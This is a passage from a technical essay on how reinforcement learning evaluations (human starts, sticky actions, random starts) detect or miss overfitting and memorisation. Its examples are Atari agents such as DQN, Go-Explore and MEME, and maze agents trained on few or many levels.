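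Normalised scores can also fall when raw scores rise. In Beam Rider, both networks scored more from human starts than from no-op starts, yet DQN's normalised score fell from 120 to 57 per cent because the professional's reference score rose from 5,775 to 14,961. The longer time limit is a likely reason for the higher scores. Episodes lasted at most five minutes with no-op starts and 30 minutes with human starts, and a player who survives can use the extra time to collect more points. In Atlantis, Double DQN's raw score quadrupled with human starts. The fall in DQN's median normalised score from 93.5 to 47.5 per cent therefore reflects changes in the length of play and the reference scores as well as in the starting state. Comparisons between agents under the same kind of start are safer.

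One such comparison, in Asterix, comes close to isolating overfitting. With no-op starts, DQN and Gorila scored nearly the same, 6,012 and 6,433. From human starts, Gorila scored 3,325, while DQN scored 125, less than the random player. Judging by Gorila's score, plenty of points were still available from the human starts.

A memorised sequence for the whole game is also unlikely to explain DQN's collapse, because in the no-op tests the agent took a random action at one decision in 20, or about 225 times in a full five-minute episode. The network could have replayed sequences of a second or so between random actions, but the most likely cause of most of its loss in Asterix is that it had never learned what to do in such states.

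Gorila beat DQN in 31 of the 49 games with no-op starts and in 41 with human starts. Nair and colleagues similarly suggested that Gorila may have done better because its 100 parallel players had visited many more states. Gorila also used much more computation and a different rule for updating the network, so the comparison does not prove that the variety of states was responsible.

### Does a smaller drop rule out exploiting determinism?

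Van Hasselt and colleagues were probably right that Double DQN did not replay whole games, but the random actions in the no-op tests are better evidence for this than the size of the drop in score. A smaller drop shows at most that Double DQN depends less on familiar states than DQN does.

The averages also hide failures in individual games. DQN scored below the random player in seven of the 49 games from human starts, but in none from no-op starts. Double DQN scored below the random player in three games from human starts: Gravitar, Private Eye and Wizard of Wor. In Wizard of Wor, its score was 97 per cent lower than with no-op starts, and lower than DQN's. The tuned version of Double DQN scored about 6,200 from the same human starts, so much higher scores were possible from those positions.

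The game is still deterministic after a human start, so a policy that relies on enemies moving exactly the same way every time can still do so whenever it returns to a familiar situation. The DQN scores that Machado and colleagues measured under sticky actions don't show whether networks trained without sticky actions rely on this repetition, because the networks they tested had also trained with them.

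### Changing one thing at a time in Amidar

In Amidar, the player walks along the lines of a grid, avoiding five enemies, and earns points the first time it covers each segment. With human starts, DQN's score fell from 740 to 133 and Double DQN's from 702 to 188, while the professional's reference score changed little, from 1,676 to 1,540. A human start changes many things at once, including the positions of the player and enemies and which segments are already covered, so these scores don't show which change caused the networks to fail.

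Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) wrote their own version of Amidar for *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which they could alter each part of the game separately. They divided states into three sets. On-policy states are those the agent meets when it follows its own policy from the normal start. Off-policy states are those it could reach by acting differently. Unreachable states are valid positions that no sequence of actions from the normal start can produce, such as a board with a segment covered before anyone has moved.

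Their standard for good performance has two parts. The agent's predicted reward v̂(s) should be close to the reward v_π(s) that it actually goes on to collect, and v_π(s) should be close to the best achievable value v\*(s):

|v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ and v\*(s) − v_π(s) < β,

for small δ and β. In off-policy and unreachable states, they ask the same of the estimate for every action. An agent could meet this standard in all off-policy states with a plain lookup table, if it had explored enough to visit every one of them. Only unreachable states rule that out.

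Witty and colleagues produced off-policy states in three ways:

- Four people played 30 games each, and the agent took over at one of nine points in 75 of their action sequences, after 100, 200 and so on up to 900 steps.
- The agent took over partway through a game played by a differently trained network.
- The agent played normally and then made 10 or 20 random moves.

They created unreachable states by changing the board before play began. They removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, added a line segment, marked one to four segments as already covered, or placed the player on a random tile at a safe distance from the enemies. The last change is equivalent to random spawning in a maze.

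The baseline agent was a more advanced DQN trained for about 50 million actions. In one example, marking a single segment as covered cut its reward by an order of magnitude, although this put it slightly closer to finishing the level. When it was placed at random or started with several segments already covered, it mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had covered a single segment. It did worse in unreachable states than in off-policy ones.

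To check whether the altered positions were simply harder, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each alteration. The agent trained with random placement collected 90 per cent of the baseline reward, so difficulty cannot explain why the baseline agent stood still after a random placement. Three other agents collected 94 per cent with an added segment, 77 with covered segments and 74 with a shifted enemy. The fifth agent, trained with enemies missing, reached only 14 per cent. Removing enemies should make the game easier, if anything, so this agent had probably failed to learn and cannot serve as a control.

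The baseline agent consistently overestimated its future reward in off-policy and unreachable states, while its errors in normal play were small and centred on zero. It collected less reward when its overestimates were larger. The Amidar agent had also trained with the double Q-learning correction, but in this experiment the correction did not prevent overestimates in unfamiliar states or the poor play that went with them. This weakens the case that Double DQN's smaller drop shows sound generalisation.

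More varied training helped most. When each training episode began with 50 random actions, reward nearly doubled from human starts and on all five alterations. When an enemy was shifted, this agent performed nearly as well as the one trained specifically for that case. Longer training raised the ordinary score but slightly reduced performance on altered boards. These findings come from one game, so they don't show how common such failures are, but the network clearly could score highly in Amidar without understanding what a covered segment means.

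Random opening moves improve play even in states that those moves can never reach. *Explore-Go* (2024), a later work on generalisation, suggests a reason. If an agent learns only from states along the best paths, an irrelevant feature such as the background colour may happen to correlate with the right action, and the network may learn to rely on it. Training on more of the reachable states removes that correlation, so a colour the agent has never seen is less likely to mislead it.

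### Training from recorded human play

Human play can also supply the starting states for training. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, using Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by serving onion soup. Their agents learned alongside a simulated partner, either a network that imitated recorded human players or a hand-designed planner with human-like habits. With "diverse starts", each training episode began in a state from recordings of two people playing together.

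Knott and colleagues measured the agents' average reward with 20 partners they had not trained with. They also gave the agents short tests in which the right action is obvious to a person. In one, the agent holds an object it has no use for and must put it down. In another, the partner stands still and the agent must take over the partner's work. The researchers varied the details of each situation and ran every test 50 times.

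Diverse starts raised the test scores for coping with unusual states and unusual partners. But average reward stayed the same for agents trained with an imitating partner and fell for those trained with the planner. Someone choosing a training method by average reward would have seen no reason to use diverse starts. Ordinary episodes reach the awkward situations only by chance, so failures there have little effect on the average.

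No trained agent passed more than 65 per cent of the tests. The planner, with its settings fitted to human play, passed 81 per cent of the tests on unusual states, so most of those were not unreasonably hard. Diverse starts may have helped partly by making the tested situations familiar, because recordings of human play probably contain some of them, such as objects left on counters. In one of the four kitchens, however, diverse starts made agents that had trained with the planner worse at coping with unusual partners. Each agent also trained for only one kitchen, so even a perfect score would not have shown that it could cook in another.

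## Go-Explore and other agents trained under the noise that tests them

Agents in Amidar and Overcooked coped better with unusual states after training from varied starting points. Atari researchers often go further and train an agent under the same noise they will use to test it. Go-Explore is a useful example because it starts from memorised action sequences and adds the noise only afterwards.

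*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) presents Go-Explore as a family of algorithms for tasks whose rewards are rare or misleading. The Atari games Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall were notorious examples. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must cross rooms full of hazards and find keys before earning much. Pitfall has only 32 rewards scattered over 255 rooms, and many actions lose the player a few points. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) report in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* that most algorithms therefore learn to stand still in Pitfall.

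### Finding a path without noise

Go-Explore's exploration phase runs in the deterministic game and, in its basic form, uses no neural network. It builds an archive of "cells", each of which groups together game screens that look alike after the program has shrunk them to a few grey pixels. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a cell from the archive, favouring those it has seldom visited. A cell that has come up in n earlier rounds gets a weight of 1/√(n + 1).
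2. It returns to that cell by loading a saved state of the emulator.
3. It takes 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95 per cent of the time so that the player gets somewhere.
4. It stores every new cell it reaches, along with the sequence of actions that leads there from the start of the game. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, it replaces the old sequence.

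Go-Explore's search produces an open-loop policy, as the Brute does. The Brute replays each episode from the beginning, whereas Go-Explore returns directly to promising places by loading saved states. On the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, loading states made the search 45 times faster than replaying actions.

Ecoffet and colleagues also ran a version with domain knowledge. Its cells record the room and the player's position instead of a shrunken picture. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also record the level and the keys held. With this help, the exploration phase found all 255 rooms of Pitfall.

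### Practising the path under noise

The robustification phase turns the stored sequences into a policy that reacts to the screen. It uses the "backward algorithm", which treats each sequence as a demonstration. The agent first starts near the end of the demonstration and trains until it scores at least as much from there as the demonstration did. It then repeats this from slightly earlier starting points until it can play from the beginning.

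Ecoffet and colleagues introduced sticky actions in this phase and used them throughout, so the network had to learn to recover from delayed moves. Each network trained on ten demonstrations from separate searches, and some of its episodes began at the normal start of the game. Training took 10 billion frames for most games.

For the final scores, they ran each network for 1,000 new episodes with sticky actions at ς = 0.25 and random no-op starts together.

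| Game | Cells | Exploration, no noise | Final policy, with noise | Best earlier score with sticky actions | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | Shrunken picture | 24,758 | 43,791 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Domain knowledge | not given | 1,731,645 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | Shrunken picture | 6,945 | 6,954 | 0 | 6,463 |
| Pitfall | Domain knowledge | not given | 102,571 | 0 | 6,463 |

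The highest score in Montezuma's Revenge exceeds the human record of 1.2 million. In Pitfall, the maximum is 112,000.

### The dispute over the first announcement

Go-Explore became famous for scores achieved under easier conditions, with only random no-op starts in both training and testing. On 26 November 2018, Lehman and colleagues, then at Uber, announced an average of 469,209 points in Montezuma's Revenge with domain knowledge and 35,410 without. The previous best was 11,347.

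In a blog post the next day, Irpan (2018) argued that the comparison was unfair because the previous best came from a method tested with sticky actions. The Register (2018) reported that some observers were unconvinced because the method depended on a deterministic game. Irpan expected that repeating the robustification phase with sticky actions would easily fix the mismatch. The Uber team did this and reported averages of 281,264 with domain knowledge and 33,836 without, which were 40 and 4 per cent below the original figures but still well above the previous best. In the acknowledgements of *Go-Explore* (2019), the full paper published in January, the team thanked commenters on Reddit, Twitter and blogs for their feedback.

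Irpan cared more about the training than about the test. Both the search and the backward algorithm had relied on loading saved states in a deterministic game, and he argued that such methods would not carry over to problems where nobody can reset the world. Lehman and colleagues had already defended the approach by arguing that nearly all simulators can be made deterministic and resettable, so a researcher can solve the problem first and add noise later.

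Searching before adding noise carries a risk, which Irpan illustrated with an archery task. One target has a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and the other a wide bullseye worth 50. In still air, the search will always choose the tiny one, and the robustification phase then has to teach an archer to hit it in strong, unpredictable wind. Ecoffet and colleagues later gave a similar example of a robot crossing a busy road. A search that can return to saved states will find a lucky sequence of steps between the cars and prefer it to a longer route over a bridge, even though no policy could follow that sequence reliably in new traffic. They said this had not been a major obstacle in their experiments.

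Another version, "policy-based" Go-Explore, avoids this risk. It trains a network to return to a chosen cell, rather than loading a saved state, and explores from there. Sticky actions are on from the start, so a dash through traffic that succeeded by luck would seldom succeed again. With domain knowledge, this version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall. These scores are much lower than those from saved states, but they meet the conditions Irpan had set for a result worth attention, which were noise throughout training and no control over the starting state.

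### What a pass still leaves open

For a policy that has trained under sticky actions, the sticky-action score is just a training score, but a high one still rules out open-loop replay. Because the random search repeats its previous action 95 per cent of the time, a stored sequence changes action only about once in 20 decisions, much less often than one of the Brute's. But five minutes of play contain 4,500 decisions and so about 225 changes, and the chance that all of them take effect on time is

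0.75²²⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁸.

Replay can raise an agent's score greatly when nothing disturbs it. Irpan recalled an agent that had scored a million points in Ms. Pac-Man by saving its path through each completed level and replaying it whenever the level recurred. Without replay, it scored about 25,000.

Passing these tests doesn't show how far from the demonstrations the policy can still play well. In the backward algorithm, most training episodes start on a demonstrated path, and the agent fails if it falls more than 50 frames behind. It therefore practises mainly in states near the path, and sticky actions at test time mostly keep it there. Only about one change of action in a million is delayed by ten frames or more, but 10 billion frames of training contain enough changes for the network to have met such delays many times. The published training settings mention only sticky actions, so the no-op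 starts may have been new to the networks, but a wait of up to 30 frames is shorter than the 50-frame lag that training allowed.

There is some evidence that the policies can do more than retrace a demonstration. In Montezuma's Revenge, the final policies scored 77 per cent more than the average exploration run. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute such gains partly to better fine-tuning of play and partly to the ten demonstrations, since a network can follow the best one and use parts of the others.

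The policies also kept going after their demonstrations had ended. In the 2018 experiments, the exploration phase with domain knowledge solved just over nine levels on average, while the trained networks solved 29. In the 2021 experiments, one network often passed 40 million points when playing without a time limit, which took about 58 hours of game time. However, all levels after the third differ only in the timing of events and the score on the screen, so the networks had learned to handle unfamiliar timing in familiar rooms. A network that had memorised what to do in each room could score this well even if it could not cross a room with a different layout.

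A test that moves the agent further from its demonstrations would be more informative. A tester could use human starts, or put the agent in a room that all ten demonstrations bypass, with a key missing. If the agent's score collapsed in these tests but held up under sticky actions, the policy would be competent only in states close to the demonstrations.

### Drops that do not come from memory

Sticky actions can also make an agent look overfitted when it isn't. Suppose that, in the archery task, wind reduces the chance of hitting the tiny bullseye to 20 per cent and the wide one to 90 per cent. The best archer scored 100 in still air and now averages 45 by switching to the wide target. An archer who keeps aiming at the tiny one averages 20, a loss of 80 points. Even the best archer loses 55 points, so only the other 25 come from a habit fitted to still air.

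For real games, nobody knows the score of the best possible player under noise, so researchers can't divide up a loss in this way. For example, Go-Explore's final policies scored 43 per cent less in Gravitar and 26 per cent less in Venture with noise than the stored sequences had scored without it. These losses could have occurred because the sequences depended on luck that no policy could repeat, or because the networks hadn't finished learning.

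In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues suggest a more specific cause for a drop in their own agent's scores. The agent, MEME, learns faster than its predecessor Agent57, which was the first agent to beat the human baseline in all 57 games of a standard Atari set. They trained one group of agents without sticky actions and another with them, and tested each group under the conditions it was trained in. The table gives human-normalised scores.

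| MEME after 1 billion frames | Without sticky actions | With sticky actions |
|---|---|---|
| Games above the human baseline | 57 | 57 |
| Mean score | 4,087% | 3,463% |
| Median score | 1,185% | 1,074% |
| 5th percentile | 119% | 119% |
| Frames needed to beat the baseline in every game | 390 million | 505 million |

The mean fell by 15 per cent and the median by 9. Kapturowski and colleagues attribute the lower mean to faulty training labels. MEME gives itself a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it judges familiarity with a network trained to predict which action the agent took between successive screens. Under sticky actions, the game may repeat "left" after the agent has chosen "up". The network is then trained to label a move to the left as "up".

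The explanation is a hypothesis, but it is plausible because the fault would affect even an agent that had memorised nothing. Kapturowski and colleagues predicted that the gap would be much smaller if the labels recorded the executed action, and checking this prediction would test the explanation directly.

They also state that MEME does not exploit determinism, since it still beats the human baseline in every game. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because in the median game the agent could lose nine-tenths of its normalised score and still beat the baseline. They also did not test the agents trained without sticky actions in games with sticky actions.

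### Lower scores, mostly the same order

Even if sticky actions lower every agent's score for reasons other than overfitting, a benchmark remains useful for comparing algorithms as long as the better ones stay ahead. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) checked this for DQN and its stronger descendant Rainbow in *Dopamine*, a software framework for reinforcement learning research. Sticky actions usually lowered both agents' scores, but Rainbow stayed ahead. In Space Invaders, Rainbow seemed to do slightly better with sticky actions than without, which the loss of memorised play would not explain.

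In a second, less reassuring comparison in the same paper, Castro and colleagues ran four agents with the settings from their original publications, none of which included sticky actions, and again with Dopamine's uniform settings, which do. In Space Invaders, the agents' relative performance hardly changed. In Seaquest, C51 led by a wide margin under the original settings, but IQN led under the uniform ones. Sticky actions may not be the reason, because the settings also differ in how often the agents act at random and in whether losing a life ends an episode. The unchanged order of DQN and Rainbow is better evidence about stickiness, but it covers only two algorithms.

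### An agent that cannot see the last action

Sticky actions can also make a task partially observable, meaning that the agent's observation leaves out part of the state. What happens next depends on the action the environment last executed, which the screen may not show.

The effect on an agent's decisions is subtle. Let p be the last executed action, and let U(s, x) be the expected reward from executing action x in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. If the environment makes one random draw per decision, then proposing action a is worth

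Q(s, p, a) = (1 − ς) U(s, a) + ς U(s, p).

The second term doesn't depend on a, so the best action in a given state is the same whatever p was, and a perfect player wouldn't need to know p. But the value of the state does depend on p, and most learning algorithms choose actions by estimating values.

Suppose an agent stands in a cell with a pit on its right. Moving up earns one point and falling into the pit costs one, and either ends the episode. If the agent entered the cell by moving right, its "up" may turn into another "right", so the cell is worth

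0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5.

If the agent entered from below by moving up, a repeated action does no harm and the cell is worth 1. A network that receives only the agent's position gets the same input in both cases. If both are equally common in training, its best estimate is 0.75, which is wrong in each case. One step earlier, its estimates therefore don't favor the safe approach from below. More training won't correct this, because the input doesn't include the agent's previous action.

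Because the ALE draws at every frame instead, the best action there can depend on p as well.

Agents often have clues to p. Several recent frames show which way the player has been moving, and a recurrent network can remember them. MEME has a recurrent network and also receives the action it last chose as an input, although the game may have executed a different one. The effect of the missing information on performance probably varies between agents and games, and none of these experiments measures it separately.

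Screens that look alike can cause similar trouble without sticky actions. In 2018, Go-Explore's exploration phase collected over 60,000 points in Pitfall, but the networks could reliably reproduce only sequences worth about 21,000. Lehman and colleagues suspected that this was because some rooms looked identical but required different actions.

### Where researchers apply the noise

The ALE's current default stickiness of 0.25 is a setting of the environment, so it applies in both training and evaluation unless a researcher creates a separate environment for each.

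Published practice has been less uniform. Ecoffet and colleagues called no-op starts deprecated but noted that many recent papers still used them. They excluded methods tested only with no-op starts, including Agent57, from their comparison with the best earlier scores. It is unclear how closely papers from 2025 and 2026 follow the current defaults. A benchmark's name may not indicate whether its actions are sticky. Atari 100k, for instance, is named for the 100,000 steps it gives an agent to learn, so readers have to check the stickiness separately.

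| Results | Sticky actions in training | Sticky actions in the reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Original DQN, C51, Rainbow and IQN | No | No |
| Dopamine's default settings | Yes | Yes |
| Go-Explore, first announcement | No | No |
| Go-Explore, 2021 | In the robustification phase only | Yes |
| Policy-based Go-Explore | Yes | Yes |
| MEME, main results | No | No |
| MEME, additional results | Yes | Yes |

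Every policy in the table was tested with the same stickiness as in its final training. None was trained without sticky actions and then tested with them, as Hausknecht and Stone did to detect memorisation in their evolved agents.

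## A maze agent trained on ten levels

In their maze experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained agents without sticky actions or random starts and added this noise only in testing. Scores on held-out levels showed which agents had overfitted, so the researchers could check whether the noise revealed it.

### Three kinds of maze

The empty 9 × 9 room, called BASIC, is the easiest of three kinds of maze. A BLOCKS maze has 13 × 13 cells and eight single-cell obstacles in random places. A TUNNEL maze is the same size, but random internal walls divide it into corridors, so the path to an object three cells away may be long. All three kinds have the same objects, 200-step limit and maximum score of 2.1. The generator guarantees a route to both good objects and the key.

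The agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels for about a billion steps. They learned with A3C, a method in which several workers play separate copies of the game and update one shared network. Zhang and colleagues used four such workers, besides the one that played the held-out levels. Besides the action probabilities, the network outputs a prediction of future reward. If an action brings more reward than the network predicted, A3C makes that action more probable in that state, and if it brings less, A3C makes it less probable. Zhang and colleagues also gave the network a bonus of β H(s), where

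H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), summed over the five actions a.

H(s) is the entropy of the policy in state s. It is largest when all five actions are equally likely. The weight β varied between runs, from 0.0001 to 0.05.

Some reinforcement learning runs fail because of an unlucky initialisation. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran each setting 20 times, with randomly chosen network designs, and reported the best few runs. They ranked the runs by training score, so the selection did not favour agents that happened to do well on held-out levels.

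The table shows the average of the three best runs in BASIC mazes for convolutional and dense networks. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, while a dense network has separate connections for every cell.

| Training levels | Training score, both networks | Held-out score, dense | Held-out score, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
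| 100 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The training score is perfect in every row, so it can't be used to predict the held-out score. With ten levels, the generalisation gap for convolutional networks is 2.2 points, which is more than the maximum score. The ten-level agents still scored above the −1 they would get by standing still for the whole episode, so they had learned something useful in a new room, but not much. In a few runs with small training sets, the held-out score fell as training went on.

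The number of levels needed depends heavily on the task. In BASIC mazes, 1,000 levels nearly close the gap. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes another maze game, RandomMazes, in which a sizeable gap remained after 20,000 training levels. Those mazes are up to 25 cells wide, and the agent sees only the 9 × 9 patch around it, so it has to remember where it has been.

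### Agent-1 on one training maze

Zhang and colleagues followed some agents step by step, including Agent-1, which trained on ten TUNNEL levels. They recorded two of its episodes on one of these levels, without added noise. In the first, Agent-1 went straight to the two good objects in about 25 steps, then wandered for about 25 more before taking the key. In the second, it followed a similar route with small variations and walked into a wall once. The episodes differ because the agent samples each action from a probability distribution.

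On another training level, Agent-1 played almost perfectly, collecting both good objects and the key in 32 steps for the full 2.1 points. Zhang and colleagues then repeated this level with added noise.

With sticky actions at ς = 0.25, Agent-1 first chose "right", but the environment repeated the default action, "stay". Later it chose "right" while moving up, and the environment repeated "up". It came back down and chose "right" again, but the environment repeated "down". Agent-1 recovered each time and finished with 2.07 points after 46 steps, having lost 0.03 for moves into walls.

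The agent failed when a random start placed it in the bottom right corner of the same maze. It stayed in that area for all 200 steps and collected nothing. It walked into walls on 134 of those steps, which brought its score to −1.34, and the timeout penalty lowered this to −2.34, worse than if it had stood still. It played similarly on a held-out level, where it collected a good object near its starting point but never left the top left corner. It walked into walls 48 times and finished with a score of −0.48.

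For comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested Agent-2, which trained on 10,000 TUNNEL levels, in the same maze. The totals below include the key or the timeout penalty.

| Test on the same maze | Agent-1 (10 levels) | Agent-2 (10,000 levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual start, no added noise | 2.10 in 32 steps | not shown |
| Sticky actions, ς = 0.25 | 2.07 in 46 steps | 1.09 in 33 steps |
| Random start, bottom right | −2.34 in 200 steps | 1.10 in 9 steps |
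| Random start, bottom left | not shown | 2.10 in 24 steps |

In these episodes, the scores under sticky actions ranked the two agents in the wrong order. Agent-2 lost a point because a repeated action carried it onto a bad object. Zhang and colleagues expect such accidents to affect all agents about equally often, which would make average scores comparable. This expectation is reasonable for agents that follow similar routes, but an agent that kept a cell's distance from bad objects would have fewer accidents.

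The random start ranked the agents correctly, although Agent-2 did not play perfectly either. It started in the bottom right corner and took the nearest good object and then the key, leaving another point uncollected even though there was no penalty for walking.

Agent-2 had also trained on this maze, so it could in principle have solved it from memory. Better evidence of its skill comes from TUNNEL mazes, where agents trained on more than 1,000 levels score about as well on held-out levels as on their training levels with added noise.

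### Why the agent's own randomness reveals nothing

Stochastic policy sampling, meant to disturb an agent that depends on one exact route, changes nothing for an agent trained with A3C, because the agent sampled its actions this way throughout training. J_train is already an average over those samples, so a test with sampled actions measures J_train again.

The sampling also explains why the agent copes with small deviations. A billion steps over ten levels is 100 million steps per level. Episodes last at most 200 steps, so the agent played each level at least 500,000 times. If it takes a wrong turn at some cell on its usual route with a probability of only one in 1,000, it will still have taken that turn at least about 500 times and learned from what followed. The entropy bonus helps keep such turns from becoming too rare.

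Sampling actions would be a real test for an agent that always took its most probable action in training. A tester could also make an A3C agent's action probabilities more even than in training, which would take it further from its usual route.

### From sampled slips to sticky ones

Sticky actions change the environment, but in these mazes they lead to the same places as sampling. Suppose the agent is moving down a corridor and chooses "right" at a junction. If the environment repeats "down" instead, the agent ends up one cell past the junction, where it would also be if it had sampled "down" itself. The network's input shows the walls, the objects and the agent's position, but not the previous action, so it is identical in both cases. Nothing else in the maze moves, so the delay has no other effect.

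The agent slips more often than in training, but the slips seldom carry it far. If two slips come in a row under the last-proposed rule, the second often repeats a move the agent proposed to correct the first. Under the last-executed rule, the chance of three or more repetitions at ς = 0.25 is only 0.25³, or about 1.6 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues call what Agent-1 had learned a "soft" lookup table, which is memorised behaviour for particular levels that survives small disturbances but not large ones. Unlike an agent replaying a stored action sequence, Agent-1 looks at its position and can correct a slip. But its table is incomplete, with good moves only for states on or near its usual routes.

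The agent had enough training steps to learn the rest of each level. By the count used for the 9 × 9 room, ten TUNNEL levels have at most about 27,000 states, so a billion steps spread evenly over them would have given each state about 37,000 visits. But A3C learns from the states its current policy visits, and a policy that has found a good route mostly stays on it. Agent-1 had probably seldom visited the bottom right corner since its early, nearly random play.

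Some theory supports the link between random actions in training and tolerance of small disturbances. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) proves that training with an entropy reward can produce policies that are robust to changes in the environment's transition rule, if the changed rule is similar enough to the original. The proof uses a specially adjusted reward function, so it doesn't apply directly to the maze agents. But its restriction to similar rules fits the behavior of Agent-1, which handled short delays but not a distant start.

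Other researchers have described the same weakness as a habit. *Bad Habits* (2023) shows, in theory and in experiments, that an agent that keeps following certain paths can learn cues that predict the right action only on those paths. This is called policy confounding. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes coping with other paths through the same environment from coping with changed rewards, observations or dynamics. Agent-1 failed at the first in the far corner of its own training maze.

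Witty and colleagues group sticky actions, no-op starts and starts from human play together as methods that force an agent into off-policy states. Agent-1 failed in the far corner of the maze but not in a cell beside its route, although both are off-policy, so this category is too broad for choosing a test.

### Coverage and random starts

If Agent-1 failed because it had rarely practised in the far corner, agents that explore more should do better from random starts, even when their training scores are the same. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. Their DQN agents trained for 500,000 steps from 40 fixed starting states, which differed in the agent's position and direction, the goal, and where the doorways were.

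All the agents began by acting at random and gradually stopped, over a period that ranged from 50,000 steps to the whole of training. DQN learns from stored experience, and here the store was large enough to keep every step, so the agents could still learn from their early random steps later in training. Weltevrede and colleagues trained 100 agents for each period and tested them from two sets of new starting states. One set kept the doorways and goal of each training level and changed only the agent's position and direction, as random spawning does. The other set also moved the doorways to positions absent from training.

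Longer exploration hardly changed the training score, but it increased the share of reachable states in which the agent acted optimally. Scores from new starting positions in the training levels rose with that share. Random starts therefore measure how much of each training level the agent has learned to handle, which the training score does not capture.

Scores in the new layouts also rose with longer exploration. This makes a random-start score a more useful, though still inconclusive, hint about held-out levels. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) points out that a policy can handle every reachable start from memory alone, like the table of best moves for ten small rooms.

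### Stickiness up to 0.99

One way to try to catch a soft lookup table is to make the noise stronger. Zhang and colleagues did this in BASIC mazes, varying the stickiness ς from zero to nearly one under both the last-proposed and the last-executed rule. The average age of the executed action, counted in steps since the agent proposed it, is ς under the last-proposed rule and approaches ς/(1 − ς) under the last-executed rule as an episode goes on.

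| Stickiness ς | Average age, last-proposed rule | Average age, last-executed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 steps | 0.33 steps |
| 0.50 | 0.50 steps | 1 step |
| 0.75 | 0.75 steps | 3 steps |
| 0.90 | 0.90 steps | 9 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.99 steps | 99 steps |

At the usual ς = 0.25, the two rules are nearly equivalent, so the choice between them can't explain why sticky actions failed to expose the overfitted agents. When ς is near 1, the last-proposed rule is almost a fixed one-step delay, and the agents' scores fell only a little. Agent-1 also played its TUNNEL maze at ς = 0.99 and scored 2.07 in 44 steps, two fewer than at 0.25.

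Zhang and colleagues explain this by the similarity of successive states. A move that was right one cell ago is usually still useful. Even when it isn't, the agent can reach its goal. Suppose an object lies in the agent's row, several cells to the right, and the agent's rule is to go right when it is in that row and to return to the row when it is not. With every move one step late, it overshoots the row, moves right one column, comes back, overshoots on the other side and moves right again. It advances one column every three steps and passes through the object's row in each column, so it reaches an object five columns away in about 15 steps instead of five, well within the limit of 200. In a corridor the delay matters even less, because a late move at a corner often only pushes the agent against a wall, which reduces its reward by 0.01.

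The last-executed rule is far harsher. At ς = 0.99, the environment executes a new action only once in 100 steps on average. Zhang and colleagues say that all agents fail because the environment repeats the initial "stay" almost all the time. But the probability that "stay" lasts for the whole episode is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. In most episodes the environment eventually executes some other action and then repeats it, often pushing the agent into a wall until the time runs out. Scores became negative under this rule, whatever the agent had learned.

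Neither rule separated the agents that generalised from those that did not. Agents trained on ten levels and on 10,000 had almost identical curves of score against stickiness, although their held-out scores differed by about two points. No value of ς would therefore have distinguished them. Moderate values left every agent close to its training score, and under the last-executed rule extreme values took control away from every agent.

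### Do random starts expose the overfitting?

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* seems to give two answers on whether random starts can detect overfitting. Its main text reports that overfitted agents keep high scores on their training levels under sticky actions, random starts or both. But its appendix shows Agent-1 trapped in a corner after a random start and concludes that random starts can detect a soft lookup table.

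Much of the conflict comes from the kind of maze. The results in the main text are for BASIC mazes, but Agent-1 trained in TUNNEL mazes. In an empty 9 × 9 room, no cell is more than 16 moves from any other and the agent can walk towards almost anything it sees, so a random start is rarely far from states it has practised. A TUNNEL maze has about twice as many cells, and its walls can force a long detour between neighbouring cells. An agent that keeps to its usual corridors may have almost no practice in the others.

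The full comparison in the appendix covers all three kinds of maze and all four sizes of training set. Zhang and colleagues report that, when the training set is small, held-out scores are very different from noisy scores on the training levels. In BASIC mazes without randomised rewards, 100 training levels are enough to make the two similar, while TUNNEL mazes need more than 1,000. With too few training levels, random starts may lower an agent's score, but not to what it would get on a new level.

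A single dramatic failure can coexist with a fairly high average. Suppose that an agent scores 2.10 from most cells of a maze and −2.34, like Agent-1 in the corner, from a fraction f of them. Its average from random starts is

(1 − f) × 2.10 + f × (−2.34) = 2.10 − 4.44 f.

If the agent gets stuck from one start in ten, its average score is about 1.66, which still looks good compared with the maximum. If it gets stuck from one in four, the average is 0.99. Reporting scores by starting cell, or by distance from the usual route, would reveal failures that can't be seen in the average.

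Random starts are therefore most likely to expose overfitting in TUNNEL mazes, in agents that have trained on few levels. Zhang and colleagues prefer them to sticky actions in their mazes for a similar reason, since an agent must navigate reasonably well to cope with a remote start. They do not extend this preference to agents that have both learned to navigate and memorised the rewards, such as Agent-3. They also consider held-out levels a more direct test than either kind of noise.

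The evidence from Agent-1 is limited. Zhang and colleagues say in a footnote that they cherry-picked mazes they believed to be representative, that any one episode can go well or badly by chance, and that their conclusions rest mainly on average scores. Chance is unlikely to explain 134 wall collisions in one episode, so Agent-1 was lost in that corner. But one starting cell in one maze doesn't show how many other cells would have trapped it.

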